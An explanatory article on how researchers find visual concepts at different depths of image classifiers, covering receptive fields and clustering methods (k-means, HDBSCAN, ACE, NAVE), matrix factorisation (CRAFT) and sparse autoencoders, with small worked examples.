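# Visual concepts at different depths of a neural network: colour palettes, textures and object context found by clustering activations

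## What counts as a visual concept inside a network

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each entry in a fixed list of categories, such as "police van" or "lionfish". It does this in a series of steps called layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from those of the layer before. Engineers choose how many numbers each layer produces, but not what the numbers represent. That is determined by training, which adjusts the network until the right category tends to score highest. To find out what the numbers represent, researchers collect pictures, or pieces of pictures, that produce similar numbers at some layer, and look for what they have in common. Sometimes the common property is easy to describe, such as being reddish, being furry or containing a wheel on a road. Researchers call such a property a visual concept.

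### From pixels to a score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of classifiers that includes the fifty-layer ResNet-50. The network takes a square of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph of a police van enters it as 150,528 numbers.

The first layer is a convolution. A window of weights, seven pixels by seven, moves across the picture two pixels at a time. At every stop, the network multiplies the pixel values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. It then sets negative results to zero. The stops form a grid of 112 by 112 *positions*. The layer has 64 different sets of weights, and each set produces one number at every position. The grid of numbers from one set is a *channel*. Because a channel uses the same weights everywhere, one that responds to a vertical edge between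 dark and light will respond to both the van's door frame and a lamp post. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that part of a layer produces for an input. It can be one channel's value at one position, or all 64 values at that position.

Later layers do the same thing with the previous layer's channels in place of the three colours. As the photograph moves through ResNet-50, the grid gets coarser and the list of numbers at each position gets longer:

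| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid of positions | Channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

After the fifth stage, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs He and colleagues used to train the network. A final step rescales the 1,000 sums into proportions that add up to one. A layer's *depth* is its position in this sequence, from early layers near the photograph to late layers near the scores.

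### How much of the picture one position can depend on

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the *receptive field* of a unit as the region of the input on which its value depends. For a position in the first layer, this region is a patch of seven by seven pixels.

Stacking layers widens the field, because each position draws on several neighbours in the layer below and each neighbour has a window of its own. Three layers of three-by-three windows give a receptive field of seven by seven pixels, to take the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). Layers that move their windows in larger steps widen it faster. For a chain of *L* layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width as

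$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of layer *l*'s window and $s_i$ is the step, or stride, of layer *i*. ResNet-50's first convolution gives 7 pixels. The operation after it keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three window, which adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels and brings the width to 11. For four layers spread through the network, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, list widths of 43, 99, 211 and 435 pixels. Araujo and colleagues get 483 for the end of the network. The two counts disagree, but both are far beyond 224, so a position in the last grid can depend on practically the whole photograph.

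The receptive field limits the size of the concepts a layer can represent. A position with an 11-pixel window cannot respond to an entire van that fills half the frame, though it can respond to the blue of the paint or the edge of a letter. A position in a late layer, with its larger window, may also respond to plain blue.

The full receptive field also overstates how much of the image strongly affects a unit in practice. A pixel in the middle can influence the unit along many more routes through the layers than a pixel at the rim. Luo and colleagues measure influence by how much the unit's value changes when a pixel changes slightly. In their simplest case, a one-dimensional network whose windows are two pixels wide and whose weights all equal one, the influence of the pixel at place *t* after *n* layers is the binomial coefficient "*n* choose *t*". After ten layers, the middle pixel has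 252 times the influence of the pixel at either end. They also show, under simplifying assumptions, that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. The most influential pixels therefore take up a smaller share of the receptive field as a network gets deeper, and a late activation above the van's front wheel probably still depends more on the wheel than on the roof lights.

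Vision transformers have no comparable ceiling. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph of the van becomes 196 patches, which serve as the positions. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the "Base" version), adds numbers that encode the patch's location, and puts one extra list, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The number of patches and the number of channels stay fixed from the first layer to the last, and the network computes the scores from the final state of the class token.

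Patches exchange information through self-attention. For every patch, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three short lists of numbers. It compares the patch's query with every patch's key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The calculation doesn't favour nearby patches, so the top left corner can affect the bottom right in the first layer. Kowal and colleagues therefore list a receptive field of 224 pixels, the full width of the image, for all four vision transformer layers they measured.

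*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far each attention head in trained transformers actually reaches, averaged over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had a mix of short-range and long-range heads, while the highest layers had only long-range ones. The short-range heads depended on the training data. When the larger transformers were trained on ImageNet alone, without a much bigger collection of about 300 million images, their low layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed worse. Because transformers have to learn the early locality that convolutional networks have by design, findings about depth in one may not carry over to the other.

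### Defining a concept

Kowal and colleagues define concepts as "abstractions that generalize from particular instances". These concepts include local properties such as colour and orientation, regional ones such as texture and shading, and higher-level ones such as object parts, whole objects and groupings. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) notes that computer vision researchers have used the word in various ways, often at odds with psychology, where a concept is a mental representation that groups things by common meaning, function or context. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, a philosopher's review of the field, Räz (2023) ties possession of a concept to abilities rather than consciousness, so a network can have concepts without a mental life.

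Under this definition, a concept in a layer is a property shared by a group of images or image regions that the layer treats alike, and that a person may be able to name. Much of the difficulty lies in connecting the network's grouping to a concept people recognise. Räz explains this using an old philosophical distinction between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes its ties to other concepts (a cat is an animal, and usually has fur and four legs). A group of similar activations supplies a set of pictures that is only part of the extension. These pictures don't determine the meaning, so a person has to supply it. In Räz's example, where people see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions pick out the same pixels in ordinary photographs of aeroplanes.

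A concept doesn't always match a single neuron, which in a convolutional network usually means one channel. Some channels respond to one nameable thing, but others respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron Räz cites that responds to both cats and cars. A concept can also be spread over many channels, none of which would reveal it alone. The methods that matter most here therefore use the whole list of channel values, either by grouping similar lists or by splitting each list into several components.

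A concept is also different from a class label. A network trained on ImageNet must choose among 1,000 labels, and its internal concepts are whatever helped it choose. Räz describes work by Bau and colleagues in which one unit of a scene classifier came to respond to aeroplanes, although the network's labels were scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". A single label can also cover more than one concept. For the label "jay", Kowal and colleagues found one late-layer concept for blue jays and another for other jays.

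A heatmap colours each pixel of a photograph by how much it contributes to the score. For the police van, the result might be a bright patch over the side panel. The patch shows where to look, but not whether the network responds to the word "police", the blue stripe behind it or the flat painted metal, and people tend to choose the explanation that fits what they already believe. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who saw identical explanations of this kind confidently drew contradictory conclusions. A concept-based explanation narrows the possibilities by adding more examples. If the same group also contains lettering from white vans and lettering on doors, the network is less likely to be responding to the blue stripe.

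Ghorbani and colleagues decline to give a precise definition of a concept. They set out three properties that a concept-based explanation should have, and they present the list as a starting point:

- *Meaningfulness*: an example of the concept means something on its own, as a patch of texture does and a lone pixel may not, and different people give it similar meanings.
- *Coherency*: examples of one concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
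- *Importance*: the presence of the concept is necessary for the network to predict the class correctly.

Meaningfulness and coherency concern human perception, but importance concerns the network, and only a measurement on the network can establish it. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by writing that the object is necessary for the prediction and the background colour is not. This describes how a sensible person would classify photographs, but a network trained only on images of vans on grey asphalt may well depend on the grey.

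Necessity may also be too strict a test. Suppose the network predicts "police van" whenever it detects either the lettering or the roof lights, and the photograph contains both. Removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so neither is necessary, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation that handle such cases. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts (none can be dropped) that guarantees the prediction as long as they stay unchanged. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose change is enough to alter the prediction. In the example, the lettering and the lights are each an abductive explanation on their own, and the only contrastive explanation contains both.

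### Testing a chosen concept and discovering an unknown one

Some methods start with a concept that a person has picked. Network Dissection, from Bau and colleagues, compares the image regions where a neuron responds most with regions labelled from a fixed vocabulary. In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from Kim and colleagues, the user supplies the concept. For stripes, the user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then fits a linear boundary between their activations at one layer. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the stripe activations, is a fixed pattern across the channels that represents stripes. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved a little in that direction.

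Such tests give definite answers, but only about concepts that someone thought to test. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the space of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may fail to choose the right ones. Räz uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to make a related objection to Network Dissection: the best match in a limited vocabulary may be wrong because the vocabulary may not include the true concept.

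Discovery methods do not use a predefined vocabulary of concepts. ACE, the algorithm of Ghorbani and colleagues, and the Visual Concept Connectome both pass image regions through the network, group the regions whose activations are close together, and leave the naming until afterwards. Kowal and colleagues call this the open-world setting, in contrast to the closed world of a labelled dataset. The setting is not fully open, because someone still chooses the probing images that are passed through the network. Both teams worked one class at a time, with about 50 images per class. A concept that never occurs in those images cannot be found, however much the network relies on it elsewhere. Each discovered concept is also given as a set of examples, so Räz's worry about tubes and aeroplanes applies in full.

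Anything these methods find therefore raises two questions. The first is whether people can interpret it, meaning that different people would describe the group of image regions alike and could recognise a new member. The second is whether anyone can check the explanation built on it. "The network recognises police vans by their lettering" is checkable if it predicts something that could fail to happen, for instance that the score will drop when an experimenter suppresses the lettering concept in the activations. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. Everyone may recognise a group of wheels that has no effect on the score, while a group that nobody can name may determine it.

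## How activations are grouped into clusters

A clustering algorithm groups lists of numbers that are close together. Researchers can use a layer's activations to make one list for each whole photograph, each region cut out of a photograph, or each position in the layer's grid. This choice limits which concepts they can find. For instance, if each list represents a whole photograph, wheels will form a cluster only if photographs containing wheels are also similar in most other respects.

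### K-means and HDBSCAN

Most methods measure closeness by Euclidean distance. They subtract one list from the other channel by channel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

K-means needs the number of clusters, *K*, in advance. It starts with *K* provisional centroids, often picked at random, and assigns every list to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its lists and assigns all the lists again, until nothing changes. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the lists and their centroids,

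$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert a_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is a list, $C_k$ is the *k*th cluster and $\mu_k$ is its centroid. The process can get stuck at a grouping that a different start would have beaten, so two runs may give different clusters. K-means also puts every list into some cluster, however odd the list is.

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) separates crowded areas from the sparser space around them. For each list, it computes the distance to, for example, the fifth-nearest neighbour, which is small in a crowded area and large in a sparse one. It then treats any two lists as no closer than the larger of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated lists away from everything else. Next, it joins all the lists into a tree by the shortest possible links and cuts the links one at a time, longest first, which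 splits the collection into pieces. Pieces below a minimum size count as noise, and their lists are left out of the clusters. Larger pieces count as clusters and may split again. The analyst can keep the clusters that stay intact over the widest range of distances, or only the "leaves", the small clusters that split no further. The analyst does not have to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

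### Whole images

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped whole images that produced similar values across all of a layer's channels. Each group is a neural activation pattern. The more common practice was to display the images with the highest value on one channel.

An animal at the top of the picture gives a different grid of values from the same animal at the bottom, so Bäuerle and colleagues pool each channel over its positions before they compare images. They tried four ways of doing so:

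- The *maximum* records the strongest response anywhere in the image.
- The *minimum and maximum* record the range of responses. The minimum adds little in layers that set negative values to zero.
- The *mean* records how much of the feature the image contains overall.
- The *mean and standard deviation* also record how unevenly the feature is spread, so that one strong response differs from many weak ones.

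The next step puts the channels on a common scale. One channel may run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, although later layers may give them equal weight. Bäuerle and colleagues divide each channel's value by the largest absolute value it reaches on any probing image:

$$\hat{a}_{i,u} = \frac{a_{i,u}}{\max_j |a_{j,u}|}$$

Here $a_{i,u}$ is the value of channel *u* for image *i*, and *j* runs over all the probing images. The method divides the values rather than shifting them, so that a zero still means the feature is absent.

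Finally, HDBSCAN groups the images. Bäuerle and colleagues ruled out k-means because it needs the number of clusters in advance, and the number of concepts in a layer is unknown. They set the minimum cluster size to five and kept only the leaves of the cluster hierarchy, since the broader clusters were hard to interpret by eye. For the ImageNet networks they normally used mean pooling and 1% of the 1.2 million training images, and each layer took about an hour.

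### An example with six images

In an invented example, a layer has a grid of four positions and three channels, which respond to white, blue and fine texture. An analyst passes six photographs through it, three of a blue object on a white studio background and three of a white object against a blue sky. For one of the blue objects, a mug, the white channel has the values 10, 10, 10 and 2 across the four positions, so its mean is 8 and its maximum is 10.

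| Photograph | White (mean, max) | Blue (mean, max) | Texture (mean, max) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue mug on white | 8, 10 | 2, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Blue bowl on white | 8, 10 | 2, 5 | 8, 8 |
| Blue knitted hat on white | 7, 10 | 2, 5 | 10, 40 |
| White gull in the sky | 4, 10 | 4, 5 | 10, 10 |
| White sail against the sky | 4, 10 | 4, 5 | 8, 8 |
| White net against the sky | 3, 10 | 4, 5 | 10, 40 |

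With mean pooling, the largest values are 8 for white, 4 for blue and 10 for texture. Dividing by them turns the mug's (8, 2, 10) into (1, 0.5, 1) and the gull's (4, 4, 10) into (0.5, 1, 1). White accounts for 16 of the 20 units of squared distance between these two photographs before the division, but only half of the squared distance afterwards, with blue accounting for the other half.

The mug is now 0.2 from the bowl and 0.71 from the gull. Any two studio photographs are at most 0.24 apart, as are any two sky photographs, while a studio photograph and a sky photograph are at least 0.625 apart. K-means with *K* = 2, started from the mug and the gull, puts the three studio photographs in one cluster and the three sky photographs in the other, and the second round changes nothing. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five could not divide six photographs into two clusters. With *K* = 3,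 two k-means solutions tie for best, one splitting off the bowl and the other the sail, so the result depends on the starting centroids.

With maximum pooling, every photograph scores 1 for white and 1 for blue, because each has a patch of pure white and a patch of strong blue somewhere. Only texture still varies. The hat and the net score 1, and the other four score 0.25 or less, so k-means now groups the hat with the net and the mug with the gull. The network and the photographs are the same, but the concept is now "contains a strongly textured patch" instead of dominant colour. The mean did not distinguish faint grain everywhere from one strong patch, since both average 10. The standard deviation would, because it is 0 for the mug and about 17 for the hat.

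Bäuerle and colleagues saw a similar effect for photographs with an artificial white background in "mixed 1", an early layer of the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3. Pooling by the maximum, or by the minimum and maximum, gave a single cluster that mixed these photographs with others that only contained bright areas. Pooling by the mean gave three clusters of white-background images with slight differences between them. Pooling by the mean and standard deviation put most of the white-background images into one cluster and separated them best from the rest.

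The two pooling methods that use the mean also produced the most clusters, and leaving the grids unpooled produced few. But more clusters don't necessarily describe a layer better. An updated version of ResNet-50 with the same number of weights produced more clusters than the original, and Bäuerle and colleagues could not tell whether this was because it had learned more or because its design had changed.

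### Image regions

The 2019 method of Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE, groups regions instead, so a wheel can match another wheel even if the two photographs have nothing else in common. It works through one class at a time:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and cut each one into pieces three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The cutting algorithm, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
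2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, with plain grey padding, and pass it through Inception-V3.
3. Record the activations at a late layer called "mixed_8" and group them by k-means with *K* = 25.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centroid and discard the others.
5. Discard clusters that are too rare. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images.

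The size limits in the last step presumably apply to clusters before trimming, since 40 segments cannot outnumber 50 images. Finally, each remaining cluster gets a TCAV score, which measures its importance to the class.

Three rounds of cutting turn 50 images into 7,250 segments, and trimming leaves at most 1,000, so the method discards at least 86%. Ghorbani and colleagues trim the clusters to remove meaningless pieces and things that happen to appear in one or two photographs, such as grass under a single police van. But the examples that people later look at come from the middle of each cluster, so they will look more alike than the cluster as a whole.

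Choosing k-means was also a judgement call. Ghorbani and colleagues tried Affinity Propagation, which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters that they then had to merge, and DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN. They report that k-means followed by trimming gave the best results, but it sometimes returned near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces, with similarly high importance scores. They could not tell whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or the clustering had split one concept.

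ACE finds both simple and complex concepts at the same layer, from the colour blue to a human face. The variety comes from the different sizes of the image segments. A small piece of sky contains only blue, so its activations will probably be close to those of other blue segments, even late in the network. A colour cluster from ACE is therefore not evidence that the network represents colour at an early depth.

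By default, *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a later tool, uses the same 50 images and three levels of segmentation, but takes activations from the "mixed4c" layer and groups them into 10 clusters instead of 25. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, lists a 2021 extension called the Visual Reasoning eXplanation framework. It presents matrix factorisation, which lets one activation contain several concepts in different amounts, as the main alternative to clustering. The successors ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) switched to factorisation, while the Visual Concept Connectome still uses clusters and links them across layers.

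### Positions within an image

When an image is cut up in advance, an outside algorithm sets the region boundaries. The alternative is to pass the whole image through the network and group positions in the layer's activation grid.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe an early way of grouping activations in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They passed a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, an older relative of Inception-V3, and kept the activation at one random position from each. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place these activations on a flat map, with similar ones near each other. They then divided the map into square cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image that would produce roughly that average.

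An atlas divides activations into square cells that cut across whatever groups exist, so it isn't strictly a clustering. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and DBSCAN, but found the images generated from the centroids harder to interpret. They also warn that changing the cell size can hide important features, and that atlases of different layers don't line up, so readers can't follow a cell from one layer to the next.

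Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, used k-means to cluster the positions in a single image, dividing it into regions they call neuro-activated superpixels. Each position is represented by a vector of activations from several layers. To build it, the method enlarges every chosen layer's grid to a common size, rescales each position's vector in each layer to length one, divides it by that layer's number of channels plus one, and joins the vectors from the different layers end to end.

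One example from Boubekki and colleagues is a photograph of a person and a car from STL-10, a small ten-class dataset with no class for people. When they grouped activations from the last three depths of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, into five clusters, the person shared a cluster with the wheels. With ten clusters, she was separate. They conclude that the person is less important to this network than the wheels are. That may be true, but five clusters were enough to separate her when they also used shallower layers, and they report that the same settings divided this photograph differently in another run. In ten repeated runs on a test image, the borders moved but the overall layout stayed recognisable. Hierarchical clustering, which builds large clusters by merging small ones, gives the same result every time but takes much longer.

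Clusters from a single photograph don't correspond to clusters in other photographs, so the team also clustered the positions from all the STL-10 training images of birds together into ten groups. One group contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, as well as a photographer's watermark.

### Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations

In *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024), the same three researchers, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, developed the idea into Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE). NAVE explains only the representations in the encoder, the layers that come before the part of the network that computes the class scores. The researchers usually run k-means on the training images of one class at a time and then pool the centroids, so that a cluster means the same thing in every image.

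The recommended setup for ResNet-50 combines the last two of its four main blocks, which gives each position a list of 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,072 numbers. Adding an earlier block sharpens the outlines in the resulting maps, while using only the last block makes them coarse. The recommended setup for vision transformers uses the last block alone, so combining blocks mainly applies to convolutional networks.

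NAVE weights the depths by rescaling each block's list to length one and then multiplying it by $C_{\min}/(1 + C_b)$, where $C_b$ is the block's number of channels and $C_{\min}$ is that of the shallowest block in use. For the last three blocks of ResNet-50, the multipliers are about 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Distances depend on squares, so a given difference in the earliest of the three counts sixteen times as much as the same difference in the last. Rescaling to length one already does most of the balancing between blocks with different numbers of channels, which is the multiplier's stated purpose. In a test on STL-10 that used the clusters to classify images, rescaling alone reached 90.2% accuracy with these three blocks, while rescaling and multiplying reached 86.2%, the lowest of the four variants.

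The main version of that test checked whether the clusters retain enough information to identify the class. Boubekki and colleagues formed 20 clusters per class, measured how much of each image every cluster covered, and trained a separate classifier on those proportions. On CUB200, a collection of images of 200 bird species, the classifier identified 66.0% of the images correctly using the last two blocks and 54.6% using the last three, compared with 56.8% for the network itself. The proportions evidently contain a lot of information about the species, though the network may not use it in the same way.

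CONE-SHAP, which passes SLIC segments through the network separately, did no better than guessing in the same test on STL-10 (10.4% with ten classes). Boubekki and colleagues suspect this is because isolated segments look too different from the network's training images. ACE also passes isolated segments through the network, so it may have the same problem.

A second test compared clusters with objects in images from VOC07, where people have drawn a box around each object. For each image, the team made five clusters and took the region whose box best fitted an object's box. They counted a success when the overlap between the two boxes was more than half of the total area the boxes covered. They acknowledge that using the object's box to choose the best region inflates the success rate, but it does so for every network. DINO and DINOv2 are ways of training a network without labels, and "Small"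 and "Base" are two sizes of vision transformer.

| Network | Training | Success rate on VOC07 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | ImageNet labels | 68.7 |
| Small | DINOv2 | 66.0 |
| Small | DINO | 63.1 |
| Small | None (random weights) | 45.2 |
| Small | STL-10 labels | 44.2 |
| Small | Chest X-rays | 42.8 |
| Base | DINOv2 | 63.8 |
| Base | ImageNet labels | 44.1 |
| SLIC, no network | – | 43.1 |

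Training on a large and varied collection clearly helps. A network trained on chest X-rays did no better at finding everyday objects than one with random weights, and both scored about the same as SLIC, which uses only the pixels. But the score doesn't reliably show how much a network has learned, because the Base transformer trained on ImageNet also performed like an untrained one. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the larger network divides objects into smaller, less meaningful parts. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a Base transformer trained with DINOv2 scored 63.8%.

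NAVE was also used to look for faults. Some vision transformers develop abnormally large activations at a few patches, and their designers add extra tokens, called registers, to absorb them. In NAVE's maps, the resulting artefacts appeared mostly in the background, and adding registers to the Small DINOv2 transformer raised the success rate only from 66.0% to 66.5%.

In a small case study, ResNet-50 networks were trained to detect pneumonia after a black box was added to every X-ray without the disease. The box then dominated a cluster that spread far beyond its edges, while the clusters for the lungs stayed largely intact. Late activations have wide receptive fields, so some spreading would be unsurprising in any network. But when networks trained without the box were given two test images with it added, the map of one image didn't change at all. Training with the box therefore seems to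 account for at least part of the effect, although two images are weak evidence.

### Choosing the layer, the number of clusters and the images

Each of these methods leaves three decisions to the analyst, usually starting with which layer to use. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose "mixed_8" as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. Reporting a network's concepts from a single layer therefore favours one kind of concept over another.

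The number of clusters is often chosen for convenience. A common aid is the elbow method, which runs k-means with increasing *K*, plots the remaining squared distance, and stops where the curve flattens. The best number also depends on the task. With the Small transformer trained on ImageNet labels, NAVE's success rate on VOC07 was 62.0% with three clusters, 68.7% with five and 66.0% with seven. On COCO20k, a different set of photographs, seven clusters did best. HDBSCAN uses a minimum cluster size instead of a set number of clusters, and this size also affects how finely it divides the images.

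Scores of cluster quality are of limited help. In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared four algorithms for clustering the 2,048 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-50 variant. They described each channel by its 8 by 8 grid of values for one image, so a cluster consists of channels that respond in the same places. K-means came first on all three of their measures. One was the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the distances between clusters with the scatter inside them, and k-means works by minimising that scatter. A high score shows that the clusters are compact, but not that the network uses them or that a person could name them.

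The probing images are the strictest limit on which concepts clustering can find. The algorithm groups only the activations those images produce, so if none of them contains a snowplough, the clusters cannot show whether the network represents snowploughs.

Rare concepts can also disappear in a small sample. One per cent of ImageNet is about 12 images per class, so a concept that occurs in a third of one class's images, and nowhere else, would appear about four times. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five would treat those images as noise or put them into a larger cluster, and k-means would probably add them to a neighbouring cluster. The clusters found can also depend on which images are used. Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of red trucks in both the training and test images of CIFAR10, a small ten-class dataset, but a cluster of night scenes only in the training images.

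An analyst can also choose images to suit the question. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that photographs of real scenes may be poorly suited to studying early layers, because two pictures of dogs can share fur and a snout but rarely the same mixture of colours and line segments. They propose adding images of plain colours and simple patterns, which might produce more clusters in early layers and fewer in late ones.

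## When one activation carries several concepts

K-means puts each activation in exactly one cluster. The activation for a picture of a zebra on grass may contain one pattern for the stripes, another for the animal and a third for the grass, but it still gets a single cluster. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) make this objection to ACE in *CRAFT*. Cutting the photograph into smaller pieces can separate the grass from the zebra, but it can't separate the stripes from the zebra, because they cover the same pixels.

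### Clusters and directions

The alternative is to treat an activation as a sum of directions, which TCAV also uses. A direction is a fixed pattern across channels, such as two parts of the first channel to one part of the second. An activation can contain any amount of one direction alongside others, whereas a cluster contains whole activations. If every channel's value doubles, the activation moves away from its old neighbours and may change cluster, but it still contains the same directions in the same proportions.

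A layer with 768 channels can have at most 768 directions at right angles to each other. Networks may represent many more concepts by using directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) state the underlying assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as three conditions: there are many more directions than channels, any two directions are nearly at right angles, and each activation contains only a few of them. The first two are compatible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

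A layer with two channels shows why the third condition matters. Suppose it represents three concepts by directions of equal length at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If only one concept is present, it is easy to tell which. But equal amounts of the first and third add up to exactly the second, so an image with both could produce the same activation as an image with only the second. With hundreds of channels, the overlaps between directions can be much smaller, but they still add up if many concepts are present at once.

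Superposition would also explain the channel that responds to both cats and cars, since each channel contributes to many concepts.

### Stripes and grass by two methods

In an invented layer with three channels, the direction for stripes is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for grass is (0, 1, 2). The middle channel responds to both. The table lists five image regions, the cluster that k-means with *K* = 2 assigns to each, and how much of each direction non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds in them.

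| Region | Activation | Cluster | Stripes | Grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped awning | (4, 2, 0) | A | 2 | 0 |
| Striped shirt | (6, 3, 0) | A | 3 | 0 |
| Lawn | (0, 2, 4) | B | 0 | 2 |
| Meadow | (0, 3, 6) | B | 0 | 3 |
| Zebra on grass | (6, 5, 4) | A | 3 | 2 |

K-means puts the zebra with the awning and the shirt because that leaves a total squared distance of 20.5, compared with 33.8 if the zebra joins the lawn and the meadow. A reader who looks through cluster A will probably call it "stripes" and overlook the grass. The zebra also adds some grass to the cluster's centroid. With *K* = 3, the zebra gets its own cluster, and the clusters no longer show that it shares stripes with the shirt.

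NMF stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix *A* and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of *W* are the directions, and each row of *U* lists how much of every direction one region contains. The expression sums the squared errors over all entries. K-means minimises the same quantity but requires each row of *U* to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. NMF allows any non-negative amounts, so concepts can add together but not cancel out. The usual algorithm fixes *W* and solves for *U*, then fixes *U* and solves for *W*, and repeats. As with k-means, the result can depend on the starting values.

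In this example, NMF with two directions can reproduce all five activations exactly. In the result, the zebra region has as much stripe as the shirt and as much grass as the lawn. The solution is unique except for scale and order (halving a direction and doubling its amounts gives the same activations).

This success depends on the choice of images. If the analyst leaves out the awning and the shirt, stripes never occur without grass. The directions (0, 1, 2) and (6, 5, 4) then also reproduce the three remaining activations perfectly, and the second direction represents "zebra on grass". The activations give no reason to prefer either factorisation. Factorisation can reliably separate an object from its surroundings only if the probing images sometimes show them apart.

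### Sub-concepts in earlier layers

CRAFT applies NMF to the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the assignment is correct. Fel and colleagues include the mistakes because correctly classified images alone could miss the network's biases. They take random crops and enlarge them to the network's input size, which avoids ACE's grey padding. Many networks are also trained on crops, so crops should resemble their training data more than isolated segments do. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions before factorising them. For a new image, it keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the amount of each.

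A layer may merge things that an earlier layer keeps apart, which makes the examples of a concept look incoherent. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of that concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. If a late concept mixed zebra coats with striped awnings, this step might separate them. The result is a small hierarchy of concepts for each class. The sub-concepts describe how the selected crops differ at the earlier layer, but they don't prove that the network builds the later concept out of them.

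CRAFT needs activations without negative values. Layers that set negative results to zero qualify, but the main activations of a vision transformer usually don't. CRAFT also extracts only a small number of directions per class, so it cannot find every concept in a layer that represents more concepts than it has channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, which stays unchanged. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built one called PatchSAE for CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. They used a version of CLIP whose vision transformer has 12 layers and 768 channels. PatchSAE learns 49,152 directions, 64 for every channel, from the activations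 at the eleventh layer.

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a list *h* of 49,152 amounts, and the decoder adds up the directions in those amounts:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,a), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D\,h$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of $W_D$ are the directions. (The full version also has constant offsets.) Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

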